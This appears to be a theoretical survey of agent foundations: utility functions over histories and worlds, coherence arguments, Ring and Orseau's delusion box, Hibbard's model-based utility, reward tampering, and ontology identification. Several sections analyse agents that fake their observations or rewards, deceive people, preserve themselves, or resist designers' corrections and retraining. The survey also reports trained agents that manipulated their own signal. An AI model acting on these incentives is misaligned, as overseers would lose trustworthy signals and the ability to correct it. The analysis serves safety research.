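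A shared function over worlds can therefore replace many separate ones, though it has some overheads. With the commenter's 10 worlds, two actions, four possible values per input, and eight bits for each utility or probability, separate tables need 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 bits per decision. The shared version needs 160 bits for the utilities, 80 for the prior, and 20 per decision to record its input in each world. With three decisions, the shared version is longer, at 300 bits against 192. From six decisions on, it is shorter, and with a hundred it takes 2,240 bits against 6,400. The argument is strongest for teams and for agents that forget, since an agent that remembers everything already has all its earlier inputs in its final record and so gains less from sharing.

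### Every policy maximises something

If an agent has a complete record, we can't choose between worlds and histories by asking which can express more or which rules out more behaviour. Daniel Dewey, whose *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes agents that learn a utility function they don't know at the start, gave a construction that fits any policy. Let u(h) be 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises u follows the policy exactly, so every agent, however aimless, maximises some utility function over histories.

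One critic objected that the construction uses the agent to simulate itself and then assigns 1 to whatever it does. This objection shows how little one learns from the construction, though it doesn't refute it. The program for u contains the policy, so only someone who already knew what the agent would do could have written it.

Rohin Shah used a similar construction in 2018 to criticise a common reading of coherence arguments. These arguments say that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory will sometimes pick a strategy that is certain to serve it worse than another it could have picked. Some people had concluded that a very capable agent must look like an expected utility maximiser, and so must pursue goals in the world. Shah replied that looking like a maximiser doesn't imply pursuing goals in the world, because a robot that just twitches also maximises a utility function.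 AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that whatever an agent has been observed to do, it may have rated that history above every other.

Shah's function assigns 1 to each step where the agent does what the policy prescribes. This works only if the interaction never ends. Suppose the policy is to press a stop button at step 3. An agent that doesn't press it gets 0 at that step but can get 1 at every later step by doing what the policy prescribes for an agent that failed to stop. An agent maximising this function would therefore keep going instead of following the policy. Dewey's all-or-nothing version avoids this problem because one wrong action makes the total 0, whatever the agent does later.

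Utility functions over worlds are as permissive as those over histories if worlds include the agent's actions. For a given policy, U(q, a₁…aₘ) can be defined as 1 if every action is what the policy prescribes in the resulting history, and 0 otherwise. The twitching robot therefore still counts as a utility maximiser when worlds replace histories.

Utility functions over snapshots can express fewer preferences, so they also rule out some behaviour. Suppose an agent starts with an apple and has three turns. On each turn it can keep its fruit or swap it (an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry, or a cherry for an apple). One policy swaps every time and ends with an apple again. A utility function over histories can rate this policy above every other, but one over the final snapshot can't, because an agent that keeps its apple throughout ends in the same state.

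Adding up a utility for each turn's fruit doesn't help either. If a, b and c are the utilities of having an apple, a banana and a cherry after a turn, going round the circle is worth a + b + c. For this to be the only best policy, it must beat keeping the apple (3a), swapping once and keeping the banana (3b), and swapping twice and keeping the cherry (b + 2c). The last comparison requires a > c. The first requires b + c > 2a, so b must be greater than a. But then b is the largest of the three and 3b is more than a + b + c, so no choice of numbers works.

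An agent that is indifferent between all three fruits might still swap them in a cycle, since every policy maximises a constant utility function. The restriction is on which policies can be strictly best, and it disappears if the snapshot includes a record of the agent's swaps.

### Appeals to simplicity

Many replies to Shah accept the construction but object that the utility functions it produces are contrived. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right but that the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used, though he stood by his main argument.

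One reply defines a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts its behaviour. A program that models the whole world and then searches for the behaviour that maximises a utility function tailored to the robot makes the same predictions but is much longer. A chess program does count as goal-directed, at least for an observer with limited time, who can predict its moves better by asking which ones would win than by working through the code by hand.

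Shah answered that this can't by itself show that an agent is dangerous. Many people have no better way to predict what their laptop will do than to think of it as trying to do things, and they needn't fear that it will take over the world. His answer works against a test based on one observer's best guess, but less well against a test based on the shortest program, because the shortest program doesn't depend on what the observer knows.

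The shortest-program test has a difficulty of its own. When a program can compute the best action from U and ρ, the shortest program for the agent's policy satisfies

K(policy) ≤ K(U) + K(ρ) + c″,

where c″ is the length of a routine that finds the best action. So a description in terms of a goal can't be shorter than the shortest description of the policy. At best it can match it, to within a constant. The test must then depend on whether that shortest program works by modelling a goal, and the reply gives no rule for telling this from the code. The choice of programming language also adds a constant, which for behaviour as simple as twitching may be larger than everything else in the comparison.

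Another reply is that most policies are too large to build. An arbitrary policy is a table with an entry for every history. A camera with 1,000 black-and-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different images, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate response to each. Any agent that someone builds must therefore have a compact policy. This rules out nearly all policies, but it still allows some that have no goal, such as a random number generator connected to motors.

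Shah thinks simplicity matters when the agent contains an explicit utility function and computes with it. Such a function has to be fairly short, and he expects short ones to lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time. They can do so without being about the outside world. For example, "the number of times I twitch" is a very short utility function over histories. Shah agrees that a highly intelligent agent maximising it could be a threat, for example by acquiring resources, whereas the robot that merely twitches wouldn't do such things.

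How unusual aimless behaviour looks depends on which utility functions one considers typical. The fruit example has eight possible sequences of keeping and swapping. If one gives each sequence an independent random utility from the same continuous distribution, each, including going round the circle, has a 1/8 chance of being the best. If one instead gives random utilities to the three fruits and adds them up over the turns, going round the circle is never the only best policy. An argument that "most" utility functions lead to purposeful behaviour therefore depends on whether one samples those functions over histories or over snapshots, and the coherence arguments don't settle which to use.

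Other replies consider where agents come from. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force could work because an agent with some goals and some aimless habits would tend to remove the habits that get in the way of the goals. The agent would need some goals about outcomes to begin with, which training could supply. A training process that grades agents by later results will select against policies that go round in circles and waste resources, however highly some utility function over histories might rate them. Shah agrees that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he counts this as a fact about the people and their training methods, which one must add to the theorems to conclude anything about goals.

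## Does valuing the world stop an agent from manipulating its own observations?

An agent whose utility depends only on its observations can raise its utility by changing what it observes, as one of the guards did by taping a photograph over its camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a general device for doing this, the delusion box, and argued that most such agents would use it. Hibbard answered that an agent would not manipulate its observations if its utility function depended on a model of the environment instead.

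### The delusion box

The box sits between the agent and the environment. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the environment and a program d for the box. The environment sends an observation oᵉ, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At first, d passes every observation on unchanged. The environment doesn't receive the program, so altering the observations has no side effects.

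Take an agent that maximises reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare two options:

- Using the box is worth at least P · 1, because the agent can set its reward to 1 if there is a box.
- Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box.

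The first is greater than the second when P > 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. This is a cautious estimate, since it assumes the agent gets nothing for trying to use a box that doesn't exist. If the agent loses nothing by trying, any P above zero is enough.

An agent that wants its observations to show that it has reached a goal faces a similar choice. Ring and Orseau halve the value of success for each step the agent takes. If it needs five steps to reach the goal but can fake the right observation in one, the box is worth using once P is greater than 1/16. An agent that values correct predictions uses the box to send itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it wants observations it finds improbable. Output from its own program surprises it less than the environment does,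 so it won't use the box consistently.

Hibbard notes that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call most of them "statements" and "arguments". One gap is that they assume the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs, but an agent that maximises expected reward explores only when it expects to gain by it. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

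The box may also give an agent reasons to act on the outside world. Ring and Orseau consider environments that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, a reward maximiser with a box behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to keep its code intact, because only losing its code can lower its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of tampering with its reward later gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now.

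### Hibbard's construction

Hibbard's model-based utility function takes an interaction history h and works out a utility in three steps:

1. Find the most probable model of the environment given h. This is the program q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h. Hibbard calls it λ(h). The programs may now use random numbers, so one program can cover many courses of events.
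2. Assign a utility U(h, z) to each sequence z of internal states that the model may have passed through.
3. Average over those sequences: u(h) = Σ P(z | h, λ(h)) · U(h, z).

The agent then plans with u as usual. This u has the same form as the induced history utility, except that Hibbard keeps only one program. Keeping one makes u computable for suitable kinds of model, but a guard who is 60% sure there is a thief would treat the thief's presence as certain.

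The agent's actions have to be part of h, because otherwise the agent couldn't take into account that it had switched on the box and that its later observations gave it no information. Hibbard's result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, because their reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents have utility functions that depend only on observations.

### Matching a variable the agent can't see

Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true (1) or false (0). At each step:

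- the new s is 1 if the old r and v differed and 0 if they were the same, with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01;
- the new r is the old s;
- the new v is the old r.

The agent observes s and v but not r. It can also replace both observations with values of its own choosing, which is this example's delusion box. Another part of its action is a guess, and its utility is 1 when the guess equals r and 0 otherwise. Nothing the agent does affects the three variables. As long as the 1% exception doesn't occur, they usually go round a cycle of seven steps:

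| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (observed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (not observed) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (observed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has a training period to learn these rules. Two variables have only four combinations, so they can't keep count of a seven-step cycle, and the agent needs a third variable to explain what it sees. If it alters its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interference, so the count must be kept outside the observations. Hibbard used a short program to check 1,458 candidate rule sets of the simplest suitable form, and only the true rules fitted. He argues, without a full proof, that a long enough training period makes the agent very likely to learn them.

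After training, the agent switches to the utility function for matching r. Hibbard's Proposition 3 states that the agent won't alter its observations. It scores well only if it estimates r accurately, which requires it to keep observing s and v.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it watches and 0.5 if it always alters its observations. The first figure should be 1, because r is a copy of the previous s, which the agent has just seen. The 1% exceptions matter only when the agent isn't watching. After one or two altered steps in a row, its next guess is right with probability 0.99. After three, the probability is 0.98, because an exception that the agent missed can now make its later estimates wrong. The probability falls to about 0.72 after 70 steps and about 0.51 after 350. Even one altered step therefore lowers the agent's accuracy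 by 0.01, so the proposition holds.

If the agent's utility were instead 1 whenever its first observation showed a 1, it would use the box to fake that observation. Doing so would give it a utility of 1 per step, compared with an average of 0.5 without faking, because s is 1 half the time in the long run.

### Beyond the examples

Hibbard acknowledges that he shows the result by examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. A simple general argument, similar to that of Good's theorem, covers any agent with a fixed prior and a fixed utility function over worlds. Instead of following any policy that uses the box, the agent could leave the box off, calculate what it would have shown, and act as that policy would have acted. The same things would happen in the environment, so U would be the same. The box therefore can't raise the agent's expected utility, provided that U doesn't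 value the observations themselves and the agent can do the calculation.

This argument gives the agent no reason to use the box, but it doesn't always give it a reason to avoid it. Hibbard concedes that if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model, further observations have no value for it. It would then be indifferent between real and fake observations, and even a slight convenience could lead it to use the box. This would do no harm if its model were perfect, but an agent that was wrongly certain of its model might never discover the error.

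In his 2015 book, Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly. But an observation can be worthless in a random environment too, as his own second example shows. In that example, a visible variable takes a new random value every four steps and stays the same in between. The agent's utility is 1 when it predicts the next value correctly. If it has just seen the current value, it can be sure of the next one three times in four and has to guess the fourth time, so its expected utility is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. If it always alters its observations, its expected utility is 0.5.

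Hibbard concludes that his agent won't delude itself, but he compares it with an agent that always does. Once his agent has learned the four-step pattern, it needs to see only the first value after each change. It could fake the other three observations and still get 0.875.

### Can the agent gain by steering its beliefs?

A model-based utility function depends on the agent's model, which depends on the agent's history. The agent may therefore raise its utility by choosing what evidence it gets, without changing the thing it is supposed to care about.

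An agent that averages over all its models can't expect to gain by manipulating its observations. By the law of total expectation, the average of its expected utility across possible observations equals its expected utility now, unless the observation leads it to act differently. This doesn't hold for an agent that keeps only the most probable model.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if a distant reservoir is full and 0 if it is empty, and the agent can't affect the reservoir. It gives probability 0.4 to a model in which the reservoir is full and 0.6 to one in which it is empty. If the agent averages over the models, its expected utility is 0.4, no matter which gauge it chooses to read. If it uses only the more probable model, its utility is 0 now, and reading an accurate gauge would raise it to 1 with probability 0.4.

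This second agent would do better with a bad gauge. Suppose the gauge always shows "full" when the reservoir is full, and also does so slightly less than two-thirds of the time when it is empty. The total probability of a "full" reading is then almost 0.8. After that reading, the "full" model is slightly more probable than the "empty" one, so the agent's utility is 1. An agent with an accurate gauge and a delusion box that could toss coins could produce the bad gauge itself by turning most "empty" readings into "full" ones. Remembering that it had done so wouldn't lower its utility, because the probabilities already take the box into account.

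This assumes that the agent forecasts its observations using both models, but Hibbard also allows it to use only the most probable one. The agent is then sure that the reservoir is empty, but it still expects the altered gauge to show "full" almost two-thirds of the time, and a "full" reading would make it switch models. It therefore still prefers to use the box.

#### Fixing the model in advance

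The 2015 book gives a version of the utility function that removes this incentive. This version takes two histories as inputs, the one the agent learned its present model from and the possible future one it is evaluating. The agent evaluates every future with its present model, so the agent with the reservoir would expect a utility of 0 whatever the gauge showed.

The difficulty then comes from later updates. The agent should improve its model as it learns more, but each update changes its utility function. A future self with a different function may make choices that are worse by the present one. Hibbard points out that the agent might therefore act to remove the updates from its own definition. He had proved in his 2012 paper that an agent that can rewrite itself won't change its utility function if the environment can't alter its program and the agent makes only changes that strictly improve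 its prospects. That result rules out the agent rewiring itself to enjoy delusions, but for the same reason the agent may resist corrections that its designers want.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion using causal diagrams. They note that Hibbard shows only how his approach works in specific cases, and they look for the conditions under which it works. Their agent has a predictive model that summarises its history as a belief state, and a reward function that takes the belief state as input. Two models may represent the same belief differently. For example, 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities may be (0.9, 0.1) in one model and (0.1, 0.9) in another. If the agent's model switches from the first representation to the second and its reward function stays the same, the agent starts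 to pursue the opposite of what it pursued before.

The agent's response depends on how it plans. If it accounts for the fact that its later self will choose actions using a later model, it may try to keep its present model unchanged or make sure the reward function changes to match the later model. If it plans as if it will keep using its present model, it has no reason to influence later models. This holds only if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent must also plan on a false assumption about its own future, though this makes it less likely to resist retraining.

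#### Misread and missing beliefs

Even then, Everitt and colleagues think that rewarding beliefs solves the problem only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the agent has done its task. If it wrongly evaluates some belief states, the agent may get more reward by entering one of them. The general argument above doesn't cover this case, because the agent is then maximising the reward function's evaluation of its beliefs instead of a utility over worlds.

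A belief state contains no information that isn't in the history. If no observation would ever reveal whether the task is done, keeping track of it doesn't help a model trained to predict observations. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain tile. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. Since the true view can come back, a model that predicts future observations must track where the real diamonds are, and a reward function can use that information.

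They also show that a reward function over histories, like Dewey's, can prevent tampering if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In the grid, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. They point out that a designer who knew which steps to reward would find it easier to program the policy directly.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but thinks a bad model would cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. This reply is fair for accidental errors, but less convincing for errors the agent has a reason to produce, such as the bad gauge, because a more capable agent would be better at producing them.

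### When the agent has to learn what is valuable

The agents discussed so far know their utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that has to learn the right one from rewards. Everitt and Hutter agree with Hibbard that an agent with a given utility function over states of the environment has no reason to fake its rewards, since rewards don't appear in what it maximises. But an agent that treats rewards as evidence about its utility function may have a reason to fake them.

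Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one assigning 1 to a certain state and the other assigning 0. It could learn which is right from an accurate reward. If it first rigs its sensor to report 1, and then interprets the report as though it were accurate, it becomes certain that the state is worth 1. Before acting, it therefore values the rigged state at 1 instead of 0.5. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that interprets rewards this way values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does.

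Their remedy compares two probabilities for each reward in each state the agent might reach. The first is how probable the agent thinks it is that it will receive that reward. The second is how probable the reward would be if it came from the true utility function, given the agent's current beliefs about that function. With the rigged sensor, a reward of 1 has probability 1 by the first measure and 0.5 by the second. The agent may take only actions for which the two agree. They prove that its beliefs about the utility function then stay the same on average, although an actual reward can still change them. The value of an action becomes

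V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(u) · u(s),

where the sum runs over states s and candidate utility functions u, and the reward no longer appears.

The agent needs this rule because it misinterprets the rigged sensor. If it treated the report of 1 as something that would have appeared anyway, it would learn nothing from it, and ordinary conditioning would already keep its average beliefs fixed. With the rule, a designer doesn't have to list the ways of rigging a sensor or find them in the agent's model. But the two probabilities must agree whenever the sensor isn't rigged, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose a prior over utility functions that ensures this. They also analyze only a single action and a single reward.

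A different problem arises if the agent values people's judgement of the world, because it can then change the people. That is a real change in the world, so valuing worlds doesn't rule it out. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, has the agent compare how people rate the same course of events before and after an action, and give the action a value of 0 if it raises the rating. In its strictest form, this rule would also penalise telling people something true that made them appreciate the result more. The agent has to learn from past cases which future actions would raise the rating, and Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will do so correctly.

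### Recent work

Some recent work tries to prevent manipulation by means other than the choice of utility function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as interfering with how rewards are computed or observed, and distinguishes it from exploiting a badly chosen reward. It proposes building systems in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it. Wyeth and Hutter, who cite Hibbard's paper, leave the choice of utility function open. Their version of AIXI can have observation-only utility functions that favour the delusion box, or some induced utility functions that don't.

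Results about ideal agents may also not carry over to trained ones. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could relieve a simulated need themselves instead of doing their task. They did so in both tasks, even though the total reward for relieving the need was capped and doing the task was the best policy in every setting the experimenters checked. When resetting the signal carried a modest penalty, the agents did the task again. The experiment doesn't test Hibbard's proposal, because these agents were rewarded for their own internal condition. But it shows that training can produce an agent that manipulates its signal even when the best policy would not, while Hibbard's proposition is about an agent that already chooses the best policy.

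## How can a utility function refer to a world the agent has yet to learn about?

The guard's utility function was easy to write because every world in its table had a label, "diamond stays" or "diamond gone". An agent that learns about its environment from experience starts without such a table. It gradually develops a theory that predicts its observations, and its designer must specify in advance how to find the diamond in that theory.

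Soares illustrates the problem with a goal that chemistry defines exactly. An agent's score is the total, over time, of the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, as in diamond. Soares models the world as a Turing machine together with the agent's actions and observations. Computing the score requires finding the carbon atoms in that machine's computation.

The designer knows which symbols in the machine's output stand for a camera image, because the environment has to send images in a form the agent can receive. But the work tape has no agreed format. One program could store a list of atoms with their positions, another a list of bonds without positions, and a third the density of matter at every point of a grid. All three could send the agent the same images, yet a rule that counts diamonds on the first tape would give nonsense on the other two. AIXI avoids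 this difficulty because its rewards arrive with its observations. Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding a goal's terms inside a model of the world.

Labels alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent's physics may not have atoms among its basic parts. Soares expects any detailed model of a world with diamonds to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but in quantum mechanics the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. Even in nuclear physics there are edge cases, such as a carbon-14 atom, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but eventually turns into nitrogen. A designer who knew only chemistry could not have said whether it should count.

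Soares also thinks that a theory of ideal learning shouldn't assume that present-day physics is correct, since scientists once thought the world was Newtonian. But the wider the range of theories an agent can adopt, the less the designer can say about where to find diamonds in them.

### Matching a description to the learned model

Hibbard's utility function depends on a model the agent hasn't yet learned when the designer writes the function. He distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, the agent can start with both the model and the utility function. If the designer knows something about the environment but it is too complex to program in advance, the utility function has to contain specifications that the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. Hibbard puts the physical world in this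 group. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, no model-based utility function is possible.

Hibbard doesn't think other utility functions avoid the problem in the last case. Rewarding the agent through its observations requires assuming that the environment will give it accurate information about what to do, and he counts that as significant knowledge. A goal defined on observations has the same problem, because a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't tell which observations to aim for.

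A specification can be almost anything that helps identify its object, such as a text description, an image, a sound recording or a table of numbers. For the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the specification might include his name, address and photograph. The agent then has to find a structure in its model that matches these and another that represents his health. Hibbard thinks people do something similar when they learn about the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers. He assumes that a matching algorithm exists and leaves its details to research on recognising people and objects.

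In Hibbard's example with the variables s, r and v, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed". This matched r, because the agent observed s and v. If the learned model had contained no unobserved variable, nothing would have matched. Hibbard says that such an agent may fail, or may keep learning in the hope of finding a match. If the model had contained two unobserved variables, both would have matched, and he gives no rule for choosing between them.

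Too many matches could be worse than none. A description of diamond's structure might fit both a crystal in a vault and a chemist's computer simulation of one. If the agent counts every match, and simulated crystals are easier to make than real ones, it will make simulated ones. The designer can add that the diamond must not be inside a computer, but then the designer must also specify what a computer is.

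#### Two models with the same predictions

Even a unique match can be wrong. Let r\* be the opposite of r, so that r\* is 1 whenever r is 0. The following rules use r\* in place of r:

- the new s is 1 if the old r\* and v were the same and 0 if they differed, with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01;
- the new r\* is the opposite of the old s;
- the new v is the opposite of the old r\*.

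These rules give every sequence of observations the same probability as Hibbard's rules do. They also contain exactly one variable that the agent doesn't observe, so the specification matches r\*. An agent that learned this model would make its guess equal to r\*, and it would score 0 by the designer's standard whenever its estimate was accurate.

Hibbard's agent avoids this only because its prior favours short programs and the second set of rules needs two more negations than the first. If each negation takes one bit, the second model has a quarter of the first one's prior weight, and no observation will change that ratio. The prior therefore helps the agent predict and also determines what its goal refers to.

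Models with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions, an idea that *Natural Latents* (2025) says the philosopher W. V. Quine popularised. *Natural Latents* considers two agents that make the same predictions using different latent variables, which are variables they infer rather than observe. It gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent variables are functions of the other's. The result still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. *Natural Latents* also cites the fact that language works at all as evidence that people's internal concepts largely converge.

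A guarantee of this kind would help with diamonds. If "diamond" in the designer's model is a function of the variables in the agent's model, then there is a rule for counting diamonds in the agent's model, but the designer still has to find it. The variables r and r\* are functions of each other, since each is the other's opposite, but the description "the variable that is not observed" fits both.

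### Translating the old utility function

Suppose an agent starts with a simple model of the world that its designer understands and has written a utility function for, and later replaces it with a better model. The original goal may be undefined in the new model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, the motion of atoms determines temperature. If the agent switches to a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, it needs some other way to apply its utility function.

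His method covers finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states. When the agent takes action x, the transition matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, with one column for each current state. The output matrix A then gives the probabilities of the next observation, with one column for each possible new state. The old model, marked by the subscript 0, and the new one, marked by 1, have the same actions and observations.

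The translation is a function φ from the new states to the old ones. It may be uncertain, so it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state j is then

U₁(j) = Σ φ(i | j) · U₀(i),

with the sum running over old states i. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that the names of the states make no difference. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they nearly do, φ should nearly match them up.

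To find φ, de Blanc introduces a second function, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. (It doesn't have to be an exact inverse.) Together they let each model simulate the other:

1. Start in a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of action x.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

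The same comparison runs in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · log(P/Q). This is 0 if the distributions P and Q are identical, and it is large if Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ minimise

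Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where both sums run over actions. (His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ as the output terms, but those matrices don't have compatible sizes. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

#### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

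His program starts from random values of φ and φ⁻¹ and makes small changes that reduce the total mismatch until no small change helps. Different starting points led to different stopping points. The best of ten runs gave the translation in the second row:

| Location in the longer corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching location in the shorter one | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
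| Utility if the old goal was location 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the old goal was location 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as hoped, but the translation is worse at prediction. If the agent is at location 3 and moves right, it will reach location 4. Translating into the old model and back gives this outcome a probability of only 0.36, and gives the agent a 0.50 probability of having already reached the right end.

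The last row of the table shows the same translation for a different goal, standing at location 2 of the shorter corridor. There could be several reasons for this goal. If the point was to be one step from the left end, only location 2 of the longer corridor should have any value. If the point was to be a third of the way along, the ideal place in the longer corridor is between locations 2 and 3, though closer to 2. The method gives the same answer in either case because it uses the structure of the models, not the reason for the goal.

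#### What the structure leaves open

The requirement that names make no difference causes a further problem. Suppose a sealed box holds either a diamond or a piece of glass, and nothing will ever reveal which. The old and new models each have one state for diamond and one for glass. The two states lead to the same observations, and neither ever changes into the other. Matching diamond with glass therefore gives a total mismatch of 0, just as matching diamond with diamond does. The translation could turn an agent that wanted the box to hold a diamond into one that wants it to hold glass.

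This can't happen if some possible action would reveal the difference. For example, the guard could take the photograph off the camera, so a model that includes this action distinguishes the vault with the diamond from the empty one. De Blanc's method can therefore carry over goals about things the agent doesn't see but could have checked. A utility function over worlds can also express goals about differences that no observation would ever reveal, but the method can't reliably carry those over.

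De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. He also asks whether one could drop the distinction between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. One might instead give the agent a single model with utilities for some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest.

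He suggests that, in practice, before turning the agent on, a programmer would write the utility function for one model and translate it to every other model the agent might adopt. The agent would then start with a complete utility function over worlds and never face a crisis while running. But someone would have to list the possible models in advance, perhaps as a family with adjustable parameters, and the translation would have to work for all of them.

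#### Translations between lists of numbers

A simpler kind of translation is possible if both models describe the world with lists of numbers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function Ψ for which

Ψ ∘ λ̂ = λ,

where λ̂ gives the description in one ontology and λ the description in the other. In other words, weighted sums of the numbers in the first description must produce every number in the second.

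For example, suppose the agent's theory records only n, the number of carbon atoms, and b, the number of bonds between them. Ignoring surfaces, each atom in diamond has four carbon neighbours and each atom in graphite has three. Each bond joins two atoms, so if d atoms are in diamond and g are in graphite, then n = d + g and b = 2d + 1.5g. The number of atoms in diamond is therefore 2b − 3n, a linear translation, although nothing in the agent's theory stands for diamond.

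The translation fails if the world also contains long chains of carbon atoms, each with two carbon neighbours. If c atoms are in such chains, 2b − 3n equals d − c. An agent maximising this number would destroy the chains even when doing so produced no diamond. No other formula in n and b would work, because two atoms in graphite add the same amounts to n and b as one atom in diamond and one in a chain. A designer who had seen only diamond and graphite would have had no reason to expect this problem.

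### Fixing the physics in advance

A designer could avoid translation by choosing a physical model at the start and defining value directly on its states. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does this for preference utilitarianism, a goal that seems much harder to define than diamond. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy the preferences of all individuals as far as possible. Economists usually formalise it by taking a list of individuals and their utility functions as given. Oesterheld objects that a physical world comes with no such list, since people and animals are made of the same stuff as everything else.

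He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each have one of finitely many states. A fixed rule determines the next state of the whole grid from the present one. A history h is the complete sequence of grid states, so it is a world in the sense used here. A structure is any pattern on a finite set of cells at a particular time.

To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld treats utility functions as competing hypotheses. He asks how probable it is that something which chose this structure did so in order to maximise u. Bayes' theorem gives

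P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) · P(u) / P(structure).

P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. The prior P(u) favours simple utility functions.

Suppose 1,000 patterns could occupy a certain patch of the grid. One hypothesis, with prior probability 0.01, is that a pattern's goal is to keep a particular cell switched on. The other, with prior 0.99, is that it has no goal, which Oesterheld represents by a constant utility function. Under this second hypothesis, each pattern has probability 1/1,000. If exactly ten patterns keep the cell on, and do so equally well, each has probability 1/10 under the first hypothesis, and the posterior probability that such a pattern has this goal is about 0.5. If 500 patterns keep the cell on, the posterior is about 0.02. This agrees with Oesterheld's remark that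 we don't usually think an object wants to increase entropy, because entropy tends to increase whatever the object is like.

The welfare of a structure is then Σ P(u | structure) · u(h), and the value of a history is the sum of this over all times and all structures:

Σ Σ Σ P(u | structure) · u(h).

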